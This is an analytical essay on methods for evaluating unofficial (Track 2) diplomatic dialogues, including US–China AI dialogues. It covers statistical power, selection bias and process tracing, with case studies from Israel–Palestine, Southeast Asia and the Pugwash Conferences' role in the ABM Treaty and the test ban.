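Most US–China AI dialogues operated during the two years when official AI talks had lapsed, and conveners now have a standing official dialogue to feed into. If agreements multiply in 2027, the dialogues will look more effective than they did in 2025, even if they have not changed.

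### How many cases a statistical test needs

Even with dialogues assigned at random, a researcher would need a very large number of cases. Let $p_0$ be the chance of agreement without a dialogue and $p_1$ the chance with one. With the usual 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

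If a dialogue raises the chance of agreement from 20% to 22%, a researcher would need about 6,500 disputes with a dialogue and 6,500 without to detect the difference. The sample size for each group is $n \approx 7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.1716) / 0.02^2 \approx 6{,}500$.

| Chance without a dialogue | Chance with a dialogue | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 24% | 1,700 |
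| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |

An effect of two percentage points would still be worth paying for. If an agreement on AI incidents is worth $100 million to the world, raising its probability by two points is worth $2 million, enough to pay for ten sessions at $200,000 each. Statistics can't detect an effect that small, so the lack of a significant result is very weak evidence about whether dialogues are a good investment.

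With 12 AI dialogues and 12 comparable cases without one, a study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from about 20% to 70%. Even that is too optimistic, because the cases are not independent. All 79 initiatives in the Israeli–Palestinian inventory were connected to the same peace process, which failed. The AI dialogues between China and the West similarly depend on a handful of governments, mainly those of China and the United States. If twelve meetings are all meant to influence one agreement between Washington and Beijing, they provide only one outcome to study.

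Researchers may be able to repeat Böhmelt's test with more cases by using newer data, such as the *Mediation Event and Negotiators Database* (Peter, Badanjak and colleagues, 2025). That would improve the evidence about wars and peace talks, but for AI dialogues the remaining option is to study fewer cases much more closely.

### What four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives passed on

In a structured comparison, a researcher asks the same questions about a few chosen cases so that the answers can be compared. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) compares four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem in this way. It covers what each contributed to official negotiations, how its organizers tried to pass ideas on, and under what conditions they succeeded.

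The initiatives Çuhadar studied contributed more to the process of negotiation (helping negotiators understand an issue or the other side's position) than to its outcome (influencing what they agreed or decided). The organizers relied mainly on working with influential people. Çuhadar found one occasion when an idea influenced the outcome, and in that case the organizers had carried out their strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information and there was political will.

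Having influential participants was not enough. In their later article, Çuhadar and Dayton describe the extra work involved, such as visiting the official mediators, staying close to particular negotiators, or getting someone from the dialogue into the official talks as an adviser. One Israeli organization that had run a dialogue on Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and the mediators tried out some of its ideas in the talks. In terms of the five links between a meeting and a change in practice, the ideas got as far as an official taking note, but the summit ended without agreement.

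Another barrier was that people and ideas from the dialogues reached one side's negotiators more than the other's. An AI dialogue could easily have this problem. If Chinese participants report to the responsible ministry while the Americans send memos to friends who left office after the last election, American negotiators will be unfamiliar with a proposal for sharing test results that their Chinese counterparts already know.

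Çuhadar's list of conditions is plausible, but four cases are too few to show which of them matter. Three conditions that can each be present or absent make eight possible combinations, and four initiatives can cover at most four. With only one success, we can't tell whether all three conditions were necessary or whether political will would have been enough. I think political will matters most, since neither organizers nor negotiators can do much without it, but the comparison doesn't establish this.

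### One network, several verdicts

Southeast Asia is a useful check because several researchers have studied the same unofficial networks there. The ASEAN Institutes of Strategic and International Studies (ASEAN-ISIS) is a group of think tanks from the region, formally established in 1988. The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) brings together experts from a wider set of countries and prepares studies for the ASEAN Regional Forum, where governments discuss security.

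Studies of CSCAP and ASEAN-ISIS reach very different verdicts. Simon's *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific* (2001) found some support for the idea that experts in CSCAP could innovate, give early warning and build consensus. Stone's *The ASEAN-ISIS Network* (2011) credits the think tanks with helping to bring about new regional institutions, but notes that their impact varied and was often intangible. Capie's *When does track two matter?* (2010), which drew on extensive interviews, documents and observation of meetings, found little evidence that either network had produced the institutional change other scholars described, and concluded that their influence on governments had recently declined.

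Part of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted. Stone looked at how think tanks set the agenda and gave officials a shared language for regional cooperation, which is close to the level of speech. Capie looked for changes in institutions, which belong to the levels of commitments and rules, so both could be right. The dates also matter, because a network with some influence in 2001 could have lost it by 2010.

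*Why Do We Do Track Two?* (Lennon, 2006) looked for effects on the United States government. Lennon compared CSCAP with a dialogue on Northeast Asia and a network of specialists on Russia, and conducted 67 interviews. The study covered four subjects for each network: contacts and perceptions, access to the US government, agenda setting, and policy options. The clearest benefits were better information and wider contacts. Officials rarely had time to attend but could use a one-page briefing. Lennon also found that diversity made a network a good source of information but made it harder for members to agree on recommendations. A dialogue whose members hold many different views may therefore inform officials well but struggle to produce the joint statements that donors can see.

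The founders of the three networks helped Lennon with the research. Their help gave Lennon access to people who might otherwise have refused interviews, but it probably also biased the interviews toward people who thought well of the networks.

Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, which covers dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, argues that most writing on such dialogues overstates their impact. Policymakers often make the opposite mistake and dismiss them because they see no concrete results. Kaye expects dialogues to work slowly, with participants first getting used to new ideas about security, then adapting them to their own region, and eventually carrying them to officials. On this view, participants need not come to like one another. Kaye notes that France began cooperating with Germany after the Second World War because it saw an interest in doing so, and that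 warmer feelings came decades later.

Participants in the Middle East and South Asia had no formal channel for briefing governments, so they relied on personal connections and newspaper articles. Southeast Asia had formal channels, yet Capie found little clear institutional change there. This is only a hint that good access to officials does not ensure influence, because the regions differ in many other ways.

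### When there are no official talks to influence

The evidence from Yemen and Syria is more discouraging. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) draws on interviews with 31 people and workshops with 25, all of whom took part in, organized or funded peace efforts in the two countries. Many had tried to pass ideas from unofficial meetings into the official talks and had mostly failed. They described some successes but gave little detail, and those who named specific instances were often cynical about the results.

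Organizers and funders have good reason to remember their successes, so when they struggle to describe one, that is better evidence than their praise would have been. But the vague answers may have other explanations. Paffenholz and Hashem found that many people were confused about what "transfer" meant. Participants, particularly women, also faced threats and harassment, and some may have kept the details of successful contacts to themselves.

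The main obstacle was that the official peace processes in both wars had stalled. One participant from Syria said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product." Carson met the same problem in two later Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, one on Jerusalem's Old City and one on an international security presence. Both included influential participants with close ties to officials, but no official negotiations took place while the initiatives were running, so Carson could not tell how well their ideas would have transferred.

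An evaluator should separate dialogues that officials ignored from dialogues that had no official process to influence. Most US–China AI dialogues belonged in the second group until the spring of 2026, so their poor record of producing agreements from mid-2024 until then is weak evidence that they don't work. Evaluators can now test these dialogues more fairly, because the two governments have a channel for AI incidents and still need to work out its details.

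### Access and independence

The participants with the most influence on a government are usually the ones closest to it, but they are less free to disagree with officials. Participants who are freer to disagree may not get a hearing. Kraft (2000) named this problem in the title of *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia*.

Stone reports that governments funded and sponsored several of the Southeast Asian think tanks, and that directors of the Malaysian institute often wrote speeches for the prime minister. Critics in the 1990s called such institutes "regime enhancing" rather than "regime critical". Stone still thinks these links made informal diplomacy an effective way to influence policy.

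To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose an insider's memo has a 60% chance of reaching someone who matters but only a 10% chance of containing anything the government wasn't already thinking. For an outsider's memo, the chances are reversed. Each memo has a 6% chance of putting a new idea in front of an official. A memo from someone in between, with a 35% chance on both counts, has about a 12% chance. Former officials who keep their contacts but no longer have to defend the government may come closest to this middle position, which is one reason conveners like to invite them.

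The insider will still appear far more influential. Her proposals will often match later policy because she knew what the government was planning when she made them. A researcher who ranks dialogues by how often their ideas turn up in policy will give the highest ranks to those that mainly repeat what officials already think. This is a serious problem for comparing AI dialogues, since Chinese participants attend with the Communist Party's permission and American officials have used Track 2 meetings to try out their own ideas. For each proposal, the evaluator has to find out who held the idea first.

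Independence also matters when choosing guests. Nearly half of the organizers Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed worried about the "usual suspects", people already in favor of peace who came to every meeting. Several thought wider influence would require more politically extreme participants. For an AI dialogue, these might be an American who regards talks with China as naive and a Chinese scholar who regards AI safety as an excuse for containing China. Both would be harder to persuade, but a government might listen to them more if they did change their minds.

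### Are a few large successes enough?

Some people who evaluate policy work for donors would say that this comparison is unnecessary. They argue that policy work is like venture capital, where a few huge wins pay for everything else. If one dialogue in a hundred helps to prevent a war, the money is well spent even if the other 99 achieve nothing. On this view, evaluators should study the biggest apparent successes in depth and not worry about the rest. This is one reason the Pugwash Conferences have received so much attention.

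The argument is right about how value adds up. If a donor funds 100 dialogues for $20 million in total and one of them leads to an agreement worth $100 million, the portfolio has returned five times its cost. Averages that weight every dialogue equally would miss this, and a typical dialogue would look like a waste of money.

Whether a portfolio of dialogues is worth its cost depends on the value of the successful agreement, the dialogue's share of the credit for it, and the total cost of all the dialogues, including the failures. If the agreement was worth $100 million and the dialogue deserves a fifth of the credit, its contribution is worth $20 million, and a portfolio that cost $20 million only breaks even. The total cost can't be worked out by studying only successes, and it may be large in some regions. Kaye counted hundreds of unofficial dialogues across the Middle East and South Asia.

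The apparent successes will also include false ones. Suppose two of the 100 dialogues influenced policy, and 10% of the other 98 discussed an idea that a government later adopted for its own reasons. An evaluator would see about 12 apparent successes, only two of them real. Studying the most impressive stories in depth might show which are real, if the evidence survives. However, stories often become famous because participants wrote memoirs, and those dialogues may not have been the most influential.

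The value assigned to a success can also change over time. The Oslo process began as unofficial meetings between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization, sponsored by Norway, and led to an official accord in 1993. It was probably the best-known Track 2 success up to then, and an evaluator in 1994 would have given it a very high value. By 2001, after the Camp David summit had failed and the second intifada had begun, the same evaluator would have had to lower that value sharply. Some critics were by then arguing that the secret talks had excluded the ordinary people whose support a lasting peace required.

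Some dialogues may also do serious harm. A dialogue can convince an official that the other side is more cautious with its models than it is, and the official may then relax an important rule. Fisher and colleagues warn that badly chosen dialogues can make a conflict worse. If losses can be large, an evaluator who looks only for large successes will overestimate the overall value of the dialogues.

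I think the argument works for deciding whether a past set of dialogues was worth funding, if the successes are real and somebody knows what all of the dialogues cost. It does not help a donor choose which dialogue to fund next, because that requires knowing what successful dialogues did that failed ones didn't.

### The danger of choosing cases by outcome

*Regional security dialogues in Europe and in Asia* compares two Track 1.5 meetings, the Munich Security Conference and the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, chosen because they are among the most successful. It concludes that the quality of the space for discussion separates effective dialogues from talking shops. But the comparison includes no talking shops, so it can't rule out that failed dialogues offered an equally good space for discussion.

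Studies of single successes also don't show how often dialogues help, or whether talks with the same features failed elsewhere. *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa* traces how unofficial talks between 1984 and 1990 prepared the white government's side and the African National Congress for official negotiations. The talks clarified each side's goals, conveyed preconditions and gave a group of officials experience of dialogue. The study is a good account of how dialogues can help, but it has this limitation.

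Çuhadar's four initiatives show why it helps to study failures too. Only one influenced an outcome, and its organizers had invited influential people. The others mostly used the same strategy, so influential guests did not make the difference, and the negotiators' openness and political will deserve more attention. A researcher who had studied only the successful initiative could easily have concluded that inviting influential people works. Carson, by contrast, treats the use of influential participants as a method already shown to lead to transfer.

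### How to sample the failures

To include failed dialogues, the evaluator should first list every dialogue, whatever its outcome. This is hard because dialogues that ended after one meeting leave little trace. Çuhadar and Dayton compiled an inventory from background research and then checked it with pioneers of Track 2 in the region, but short, unsuccessful efforts are the ones these pioneers would be most likely to forget.

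Funders' records are better for this purpose because funders record each grant before anyone knows the result. The United States Institute of Peace commissioned a review of more than 100 dialogue projects it had funded, and a list like that includes projects with disappointing results. Rejected applications would be even more useful, because they describe dialogues that nearly took place and could serve as comparisons.

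The evaluator can then study all of the apparent successes and a random sample of the rest. If five of the 79 initiatives in the Israeli–Palestinian inventory had a reputation for influence, for example, an evaluator could examine those five and 15 drawn at random from the other 74. If two of the 15 had quietly influenced policy, the best estimate would be about ten such cases among the 74, twice the number of famous ones. With only 15 cases, the true number could be anywhere from two to about thirty. If none of the 15 had any influence, the evaluator would have some reason to think that the famous cases were most of the influential ones.

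A random sample can go wrong if all the chosen dialogues happen to come from years without official talks. It helps to first group the dialogues by what was known when they began, such as whether governments were negotiating and how close the convener was to them, and then draw some cases from each group. The people who judge a dialogue's influence should not be the ones who collected accounts of its reputation, because someone who has read that a dialogue was a great success is more likely to see evidence of influence in the files.

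An evaluator could study all 12 AI dialogues that Concordia AI counts instead of taking a sample. But the list is incomplete, because a count made in 2026 omits dialogues that had already lost their funding or whose Chinese participants had stopped getting permission to travel. Grant records and conference programs from 2019 onward should reveal some of them. The evaluator would also have to ask conveners about meetings they planned but never held, which most will be less keen to discuss.

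## Process tracing and the Pugwash case

After using a sample to pick out dialogues that deserve a closer look, an evaluator can use process tracing to find out whether a particular government acted because of a particular meeting. This method from political science tests a causal claim about one case by checking for the traces that each rival explanation should have left. The best-documented unofficial dialogue is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957. Supporters of such dialogues say that Pugwash helped persuade Soviet leaders to limit defenses against nuclear missiles in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Researchers chose the case for its reputation, so it can show how much evidence of influence survives after half a century but not how often dialogues work.

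### Four kinds of test

A researcher starts with a claim specific enough to be wrong. "Pugwash improved Soviet policy" is too vague. "Soviet delegates learned an argument abroad and repeated it to their leaders, who accepted a limit because of it" has several parts that could each be false. The researcher then lists other ways the same outcome could have happened, and writes down what evidence, such as letters, drafts or memories, should exist if each explanation is true. The researcher does this before searching the files, because someone who reads them first can fit almost any document to a favorite story.

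*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes four tests for evidence, which differ in whether failing rules a claim out and whether passing establishes it. The made-up scientist whose memo about Chinese testing methods reached the Commerce Department can illustrate all four. Suppose she claims that her memo put one of those methods into the department's guidance.

- A *straw in the wind* makes the claim a little more or less likely and settles nothing. For example, the official who wrote the guidance had lunch with her that spring.
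- A *hoop test* is one that the claim must pass to stay alive, although passing proves little. Her memo must have arrived before the first draft that contains the method. If the draft is older, her claim is dead.
- A *smoking gun* is strong proof if it turns up, while its absence is only mildly discouraging. An email in which the drafter tells a colleague to copy the method from her memo would do. Most officials never write such an email, even when they have used a memo.
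- A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A complete drafting file might show that nobody in the department had heard of the method before the memo came, and that the drafter took it from there.

According to BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate programs, evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence. Several weaker tests can sometimes do the same job together. Collier's running example is "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer dies of a blow to the head. Hoop tests clear both human suspects, one of them the trainer himself, which leaves the horse. The clues against the horse are mostly straws in the wind, but Holmes concludes that it killed the trainer because no other suspect remains. This reasoning only works if the list of suspects is complete, and in politics nobody can be sure of that.

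Sorting the evidence also takes judgment. The dead trainer had a surgical knife on him. Collier treats the knife as a smoking gun for the theory that the trainer meant to injure the horse if such knives are extremely unusual, and as a straw in the wind if they are only somewhat unusual. The political scientist James Mahoney says more generally that a hoop test or a smoking gun becomes a straw in the wind once there is real doubt about it.

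### Putting numbers on the evidence

In a 2019 addendum, Collier advises readers to combine the four tests with Bayesian tools, which treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, connects the tests to this kind of reasoning. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

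$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. Finding a document that is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%.

In the next table the probabilities are made up, and each row starts from a belief of 25% that the claim is true.

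| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 33% | 18% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 39% | 3% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 87% | 21% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 97% | 2% |

Evaluators tend to forget the third column. A convener's letter praising a dialogue fits the claim that the dialogue worked, but the convener would probably have written it even if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so even a warm letter should barely change anyone's mind.

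### The argument that Soviet scientists heard

The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both blocs to meet at Pugwash, the Nova Scotia resort that gave the first conference its name. American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to talk to each other about nuclear weapons. By 1964 some of the Americans had become worried about missile defenses.

They thought defenses would speed up the arms race, since the cheapest way to counter a rival's shield is to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it. They also thought defenses would make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a shield that can stop 200. If one side launched all 1,000, 800 would get through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 800 of the other's warheads, its shield can stop the 200 that remain, so in a crisis each side has a reason to shoot first.

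This idea was strange to people whose job was to protect their country. American experts had worked it out without Soviet help, so at the conferences the Americans only had to pass it on. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) traces the idea from a group of American arms control specialists to the American government, which made it the basis for negotiation, and then to the Soviet Union.

The 1972 treaty limited each country to two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

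### Evangelista's evidence, link by link

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, makes the fullest case for Pugwash's influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He argues that Soviet scientists learned the American argument, took it home and helped to change their leaders' position. The evidence that they learned the argument is strong, but the evidence that they helped to change their leaders' position is weaker.

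**Learning.** In January 1964 the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and two colleagues, Jack Ruina and Carl Kaysen, took a paper on the dangers of defending cities against missiles to a Pugwash conference in India. Gell-Mann recalls that they showed it to the Soviet delegation first, as a courtesy. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, told them it was "completely crazy". Some months later, in a cafeteria at the Soviet research center in Dubna, he reminded Gell-Mann of that remark and said, "Well, it's not so crazy." He then went back to Moscow, and Gell-Mann concluded that he had made the trip solely to deliver this message.

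In between, Millionshchikov had met American scientists informally, outside the main conferences. Two Americans who knew him before and after thought those meetings had changed his mind. They could easily have overestimated their own influence, but some Soviet evidence supports their account. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a later letter to American colleagues in which a group in the Soviet Academy of Sciences credited American physicists with convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defenses were futile and would backfire. The letter dates this to the late 1960s, which doesn't quite match 1964, and its writers wanted something from the people they were praising. Still, persuasion almost certainly took place. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) point out in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that the Soviet participants had not accepted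 the American logic at first.

A small group that included the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, decided Soviet arms control policy. The Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional ties to this group. Joseph Rotblat, who helped found Pugwash, called Millionshchikov "a very powerful figure" in Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*. Frank von Hippel says in *Arms Control Physics* that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion program, helped persuade their government.

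The Soviet government watched the Pugwash conferences closely. In 1967 a leading scientist and a military official in the same Soviet delegation disagreed about limiting missile defenses, and their quarrel drew the attention of political leaders. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Soviet–American Disarmament Study group, an offshoot of Pugwash. One Soviet participant worked for the KGB and could have reported directly to the country's leaders.

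So the scientists had ample opportunity to pass on the argument, but Evangelista found very little direct evidence that they had put it to Soviet leaders. This may be due more to Soviet secrecy than to the scientists' silence, because very little evidence survives of any advice on arms control that the leaders received.

No known record shows Brezhnev or Kosygin weighing the scientists' argument when they decided to accept limits. In June 1967, three years after Millionshchikov changed his mind, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued for limits at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected the idea. That rules out the simplest version of the claim, in which a convinced scientist quickly convinced the government. The argument could still have influenced the government more slowly. Soviet officials later adopted the American language about stability, in public and in private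 talks. They may have come to believe it, or they may only have been using terms that the Americans liked.

The most tempting evidence of Pugwash influence is a report that Millionshchikov prepared for the leadership of the Academy of Sciences in September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes the report, in which Millionshchikov wrote that governments had later examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in drafting treaties. By Evangelista's account, he credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention.

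Millionshchikov, a Soviet insider, named the treaty in an internal report, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it first appears. Evangelista and colleagues note that he was trying to justify continued government support for the Soviet group. An organizer who wants his funding renewed will claim credit for the six most important treaties of the past decade whether or not he influenced them, so the likelihood ratio is only a little above 1. The report is better evidence that Millionshchikov expected the Academy to find the claim believable.

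**Practice.** Neither country built a defense of its whole territory while the treaty was in force. But by 1972 neither had a plan likely to produce an effective one, so without the treaty they might have acted much the same over the next few years.

### The rival explanations

| Explanation | Trace it should have left | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash scientists persuaded the leaders | Advice from the scientists before the decision | Good access, but very little sign of direct advice |
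| Defenses cost too much | Pressure to save money on weapons | Economic strain, which favored restraint in general |
| The technology didn't work | Failed projects and gloomy technical assessments | Both, although work on lasers continued |
| Soviet critics reached the same view alone | Objections from people who had never attended | Several such critics |
| American officials made the case | Direct approaches to Soviet officials | Approaches from January 1964 onward |
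| The leaders wanted an agreement with Washington | Readiness to accept whatever limits were on offer | A strong wish for an arms control success |

Technical failure is the most serious rival explanation. If Soviet leaders had concluded that their interceptors would never work, they could have signed a treaty against interceptors without losing anything or accepting any theory about stability. Evangelista thinks many on the Soviet side still had too much faith in the technology for this to explain the leaders' decision. The evidence on what the leaders believed is unclear.

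In the treaty, the two governments agreed to discuss limits on any future defenses "based on other physical principles". The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* attributes this clause to a powerful laser that Soviet engineers were testing in Kazakhstan in the hope of shooting down missiles, under a director with family ties to the leadership. This suggests that Soviet leaders had not given up on missile defense altogether, which counts against technical pessimism as the whole explanation. It also counts against Pugwash's influence as the explanation, because leaders who really believed that an effective shield would be dangerous to both sides would have had less reason to protect a project to build one. The clause fits best with leaders who were willing to give up a weapon that didn't work but wanted to keep one that might.

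Official American channels are nearly as strong a rival explanation. In his memoir, *On Libya Antimissile defense*, the Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023) dates what seems to have been the first American appeal to January 16, 1964. That day McNamara and William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised a ban on missile defenses with the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Gell-Mann and his colleagues presented their paper in India that same month. Timerbaev adds that Moscow also heard of approaches to a deputy foreign minister and to well-known Soviet participants in Pugwash, and that his job was to gather all of this information.

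Timerbaev's account is good evidence that news of what Americans told Soviet Pugwash scientists reached the Foreign Ministry, and most dialogues lack such evidence. But it also means that the ministry had the same message from the US defense secretary, who could offer a treaty. The Americans in India had close government ties too. Kaysen had just left a post as deputy to the president's national security adviser, and Ruina ran, or had recently run, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Soviet officials could reasonably have taken the paper as a signal from Washington.

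Soviet critics who had never been to Pugwash are a weaker rival explanation, because there were few of them and they were unusually independent. But for one of them, Andrei Sakharov, there is direct evidence that he made his argument to people near the top, which is missing for the Pugwash scientists. In July 1967 Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership in favor of an agreement with the Americans to hold back missile defenses. There is little sign that the letter persuaded them.

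Evangelista argues that none of the other reasons would have been decisive for the leaders on its own. Even if so, the scientists may not have been necessary, because five reasons that are each too weak can be enough together. Collier's addendum cites the political scientist Sherry Zaks for a related point, that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. High costs, failed tests and the scientists' advice could all have pushed Brezhnev the same way. So the claim that Pugwash contributed is much easier to defend than the claim that it produced the treaty.

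The claim also covers only the Soviet side of the treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration was pursuing disarmament, stability and military advantage at once, and the scientists had argued only for stability.

### What historians conclude

Historians mostly agree that Pugwash mattered but are cautious about how much. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) distinguish direct influence on a policy from influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. They also call Evangelista's book the only in-depth study to place the Soviet group in international politics, which means there is no study of the same depth to check it against.

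Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists obstacles to research, including the privacy of the meetings and the organization's complicated structure. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, a summary by the funder that paid for the review, reports that historians link Pugwash above all to the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty, and that people closely involved in both negotiations credited the conferences directly. This testimony is stronger evidence than Millionshchikov's, since a negotiator gains little by sharing the credit. But it is still testimony, and the summary does not rest on a review of a detailed case for Pugwash's impact.

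Other assessments are less favorable. Kubbig (1998) used sources that nobody had evaluated systematically and found that Pugwash was important as a place for communication but had limits. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, write of its "modest impact on world politics". Participants, above all Rotblat, wrote many of the older histories, so there are fewer independent opinions than books praising Pugwash.

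### A worked sum

The Bayesian version requires a researcher to state how much weight each piece of evidence carries. Suppose the claim is that arguments from Pugwash contributed to the Soviet decision to accept limits, and that its starting probability is 25%. This is higher than the 8% for a typical chain in the earlier made-up example because these scientists had unusually good access to power. Since the starting probability already reflects that access, the researcher can't count it again as evidence. All the ratios below are illustrative.

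1. *Millionshchikov's change of mind.* Suppose the chance of finding a story like the one about the cafeteria is 60% if the claim is true and 15% if it is false. The ratio is 4.
2. *The argument reaching the Soviet establishment.* Gell-Mann also recalls that the idea of limiting defenses caught hold a little in both governments. Put this at 50% against 25%, a ratio of 2.
3. *No record of the scientists' advice in the final decision.* Such a gap is likely either way in a secretive state, but a little less likely if the advice mattered. Put it at 60% against 80%, a ratio of 0.75.

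The starting odds are 1 to 3, so

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 4 \times 2 \times 0.75 = 2$$

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67%.

But the first two items come from the same man. Gell-Mann inferred that the idea had reached the establishment partly from the conversation in the cafeteria, which is already in the sum. If his inference adds nothing to the story, its ratio is 1, and

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 4 \times 1 \times 0.75 = 1$$

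This gives a probability of 50%. An evaluator who counts interviews with six participants from one dinner as six pieces of evidence makes the same mistake on a larger scale.

The ratio of 4 may also be too high. Millionshchikov could have changed his mind and then had no effect on the leaders, so his conversion is fairly likely even if the claim is false. If the 15% should be 30%, the ratio falls to 2, and the result without Gell-Mann's second item is 33%. On these figures, the evidence raises a careful reader's confidence in the claim from 25% to only somewhere between 33% and 67%. The calculation can't narrow that range, and its result depends most on how often a convinced scientist fails to convince a government.

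Any estimate in this range might be enough to justify a donor's support. The American Pugwash group took in $21,000 in 1964, the year Millionshchikov changed his mind. That is roughly $210,000 in today's money, about twice the $100,000 Founders Pledge grant for the Brookings AI dialogue. Other national groups and the central office had their own costs, but even a one-in-three chance of having contributed to the first major US–Soviet arms limits would be cheap at several times that amount.

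### The black boxes and the test ban

The test ban left clearer evidence over a shorter period. By 1962 talks on banning nuclear tests had stalled over verification. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but Soviet officials regarded inspectors as spies. In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", that would record tremors inside each country without foreign staff. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three such stations on Soviet territory.

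Here a specific, dated proposal was followed three months later by a letter from Khrushchev containing the same idea. For the first three links, this is better evidence than anything in the ABM case. It is still unclear who had the idea first. Soviet scientists probably would not have signed such a proposal without official approval, so the Soviet government may have used them to see how the Americans would react. In that case Pugwash was a useful channel for an official idea, and the match between the proposal and the letter is no evidence that scientists changed Khrushchev's mind.

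The boxes did not solve the problem, because the Americans still wanted inspections as well and the two sides could not agree on how many. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, so it did not need seismic stations. The proposal had reached the heads of both governments but was not part of the agreement. It may have kept the talks going through a difficult winter, a contribution that the treaty text alone would not show. The four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives that Çuhadar studied mostly made contributions of this kind.

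A *Physics Today* review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* praises the detail with which the book follows Khrushchev's changing approach to the test ban. Few other dialogues could support such a detailed account.

### What made Pugwash traceable

The argument against missile defenses was unusual enough to recognize wherever it appeared, whereas a call for "dialogue" or "responsible development" would have been impossible to trace from one meeting to the next. The case also includes a named man who rejected the argument in January and accepted it within the year.

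Historians also needed archives. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Evangelista gained access in Moscow to the records of the Academy of Sciences, the party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, and found Millionshchikov's report among his papers. But the conversation notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* record that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Kraft and colleagues point out that many nuclear documents remain classified.

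Memoirs filled some of the gaps, but they contain errors. Gell-Mann puts the Glassboro summit in 1965, two years too early. This doesn't discredit his memory of the remark in the cafeteria, since people remember a striking remark better than a date. But process tracing depends on the order of events, and a two-year error can make a cause look like an effect. Researchers can check a summit against newspapers, but they can't check a private conversation that way.

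Evangelista's book came out 35 years after the conference in India and 27 years after the treaty. At the same pace, the first thorough study of an AI dialogue held in 2026 would appear in 2061, and only if the relevant Chinese archives had opened by then.

Two features of the Soviet case also made influence easier to exert and to see. First, contacts were rare, so each one stood out. Founders Pledge cites Evangelista's finding that Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the military balance, because their own government kept these secret. Second, power was concentrated. When a handful of people decide, persuading one of them can be enough, and historians have fewer decision-makers to investigate. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that after 1989 Russian supporters of disarmament became freer to campaign but less able to get their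 policies adopted.

In Evangelista's comparison with China, the first of these advantages is gone. Unofficial contacts between Americans and Chinese are extensive, so meetings between arms control scientists are less special, and a Chinese official who uses an American idea could have picked it up in many places. Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the access to leaders that Soviet physicists had. American records are easier to obtain, but scientists in the United States have always had to compete with other groups for officials' attention, so the records contain many more possible sources of influence. Anyone who tries to trace a recent agreement, such as the 2024 understanding between the United States and China on AI and nuclear weapons, has to work without either government's internal papers.

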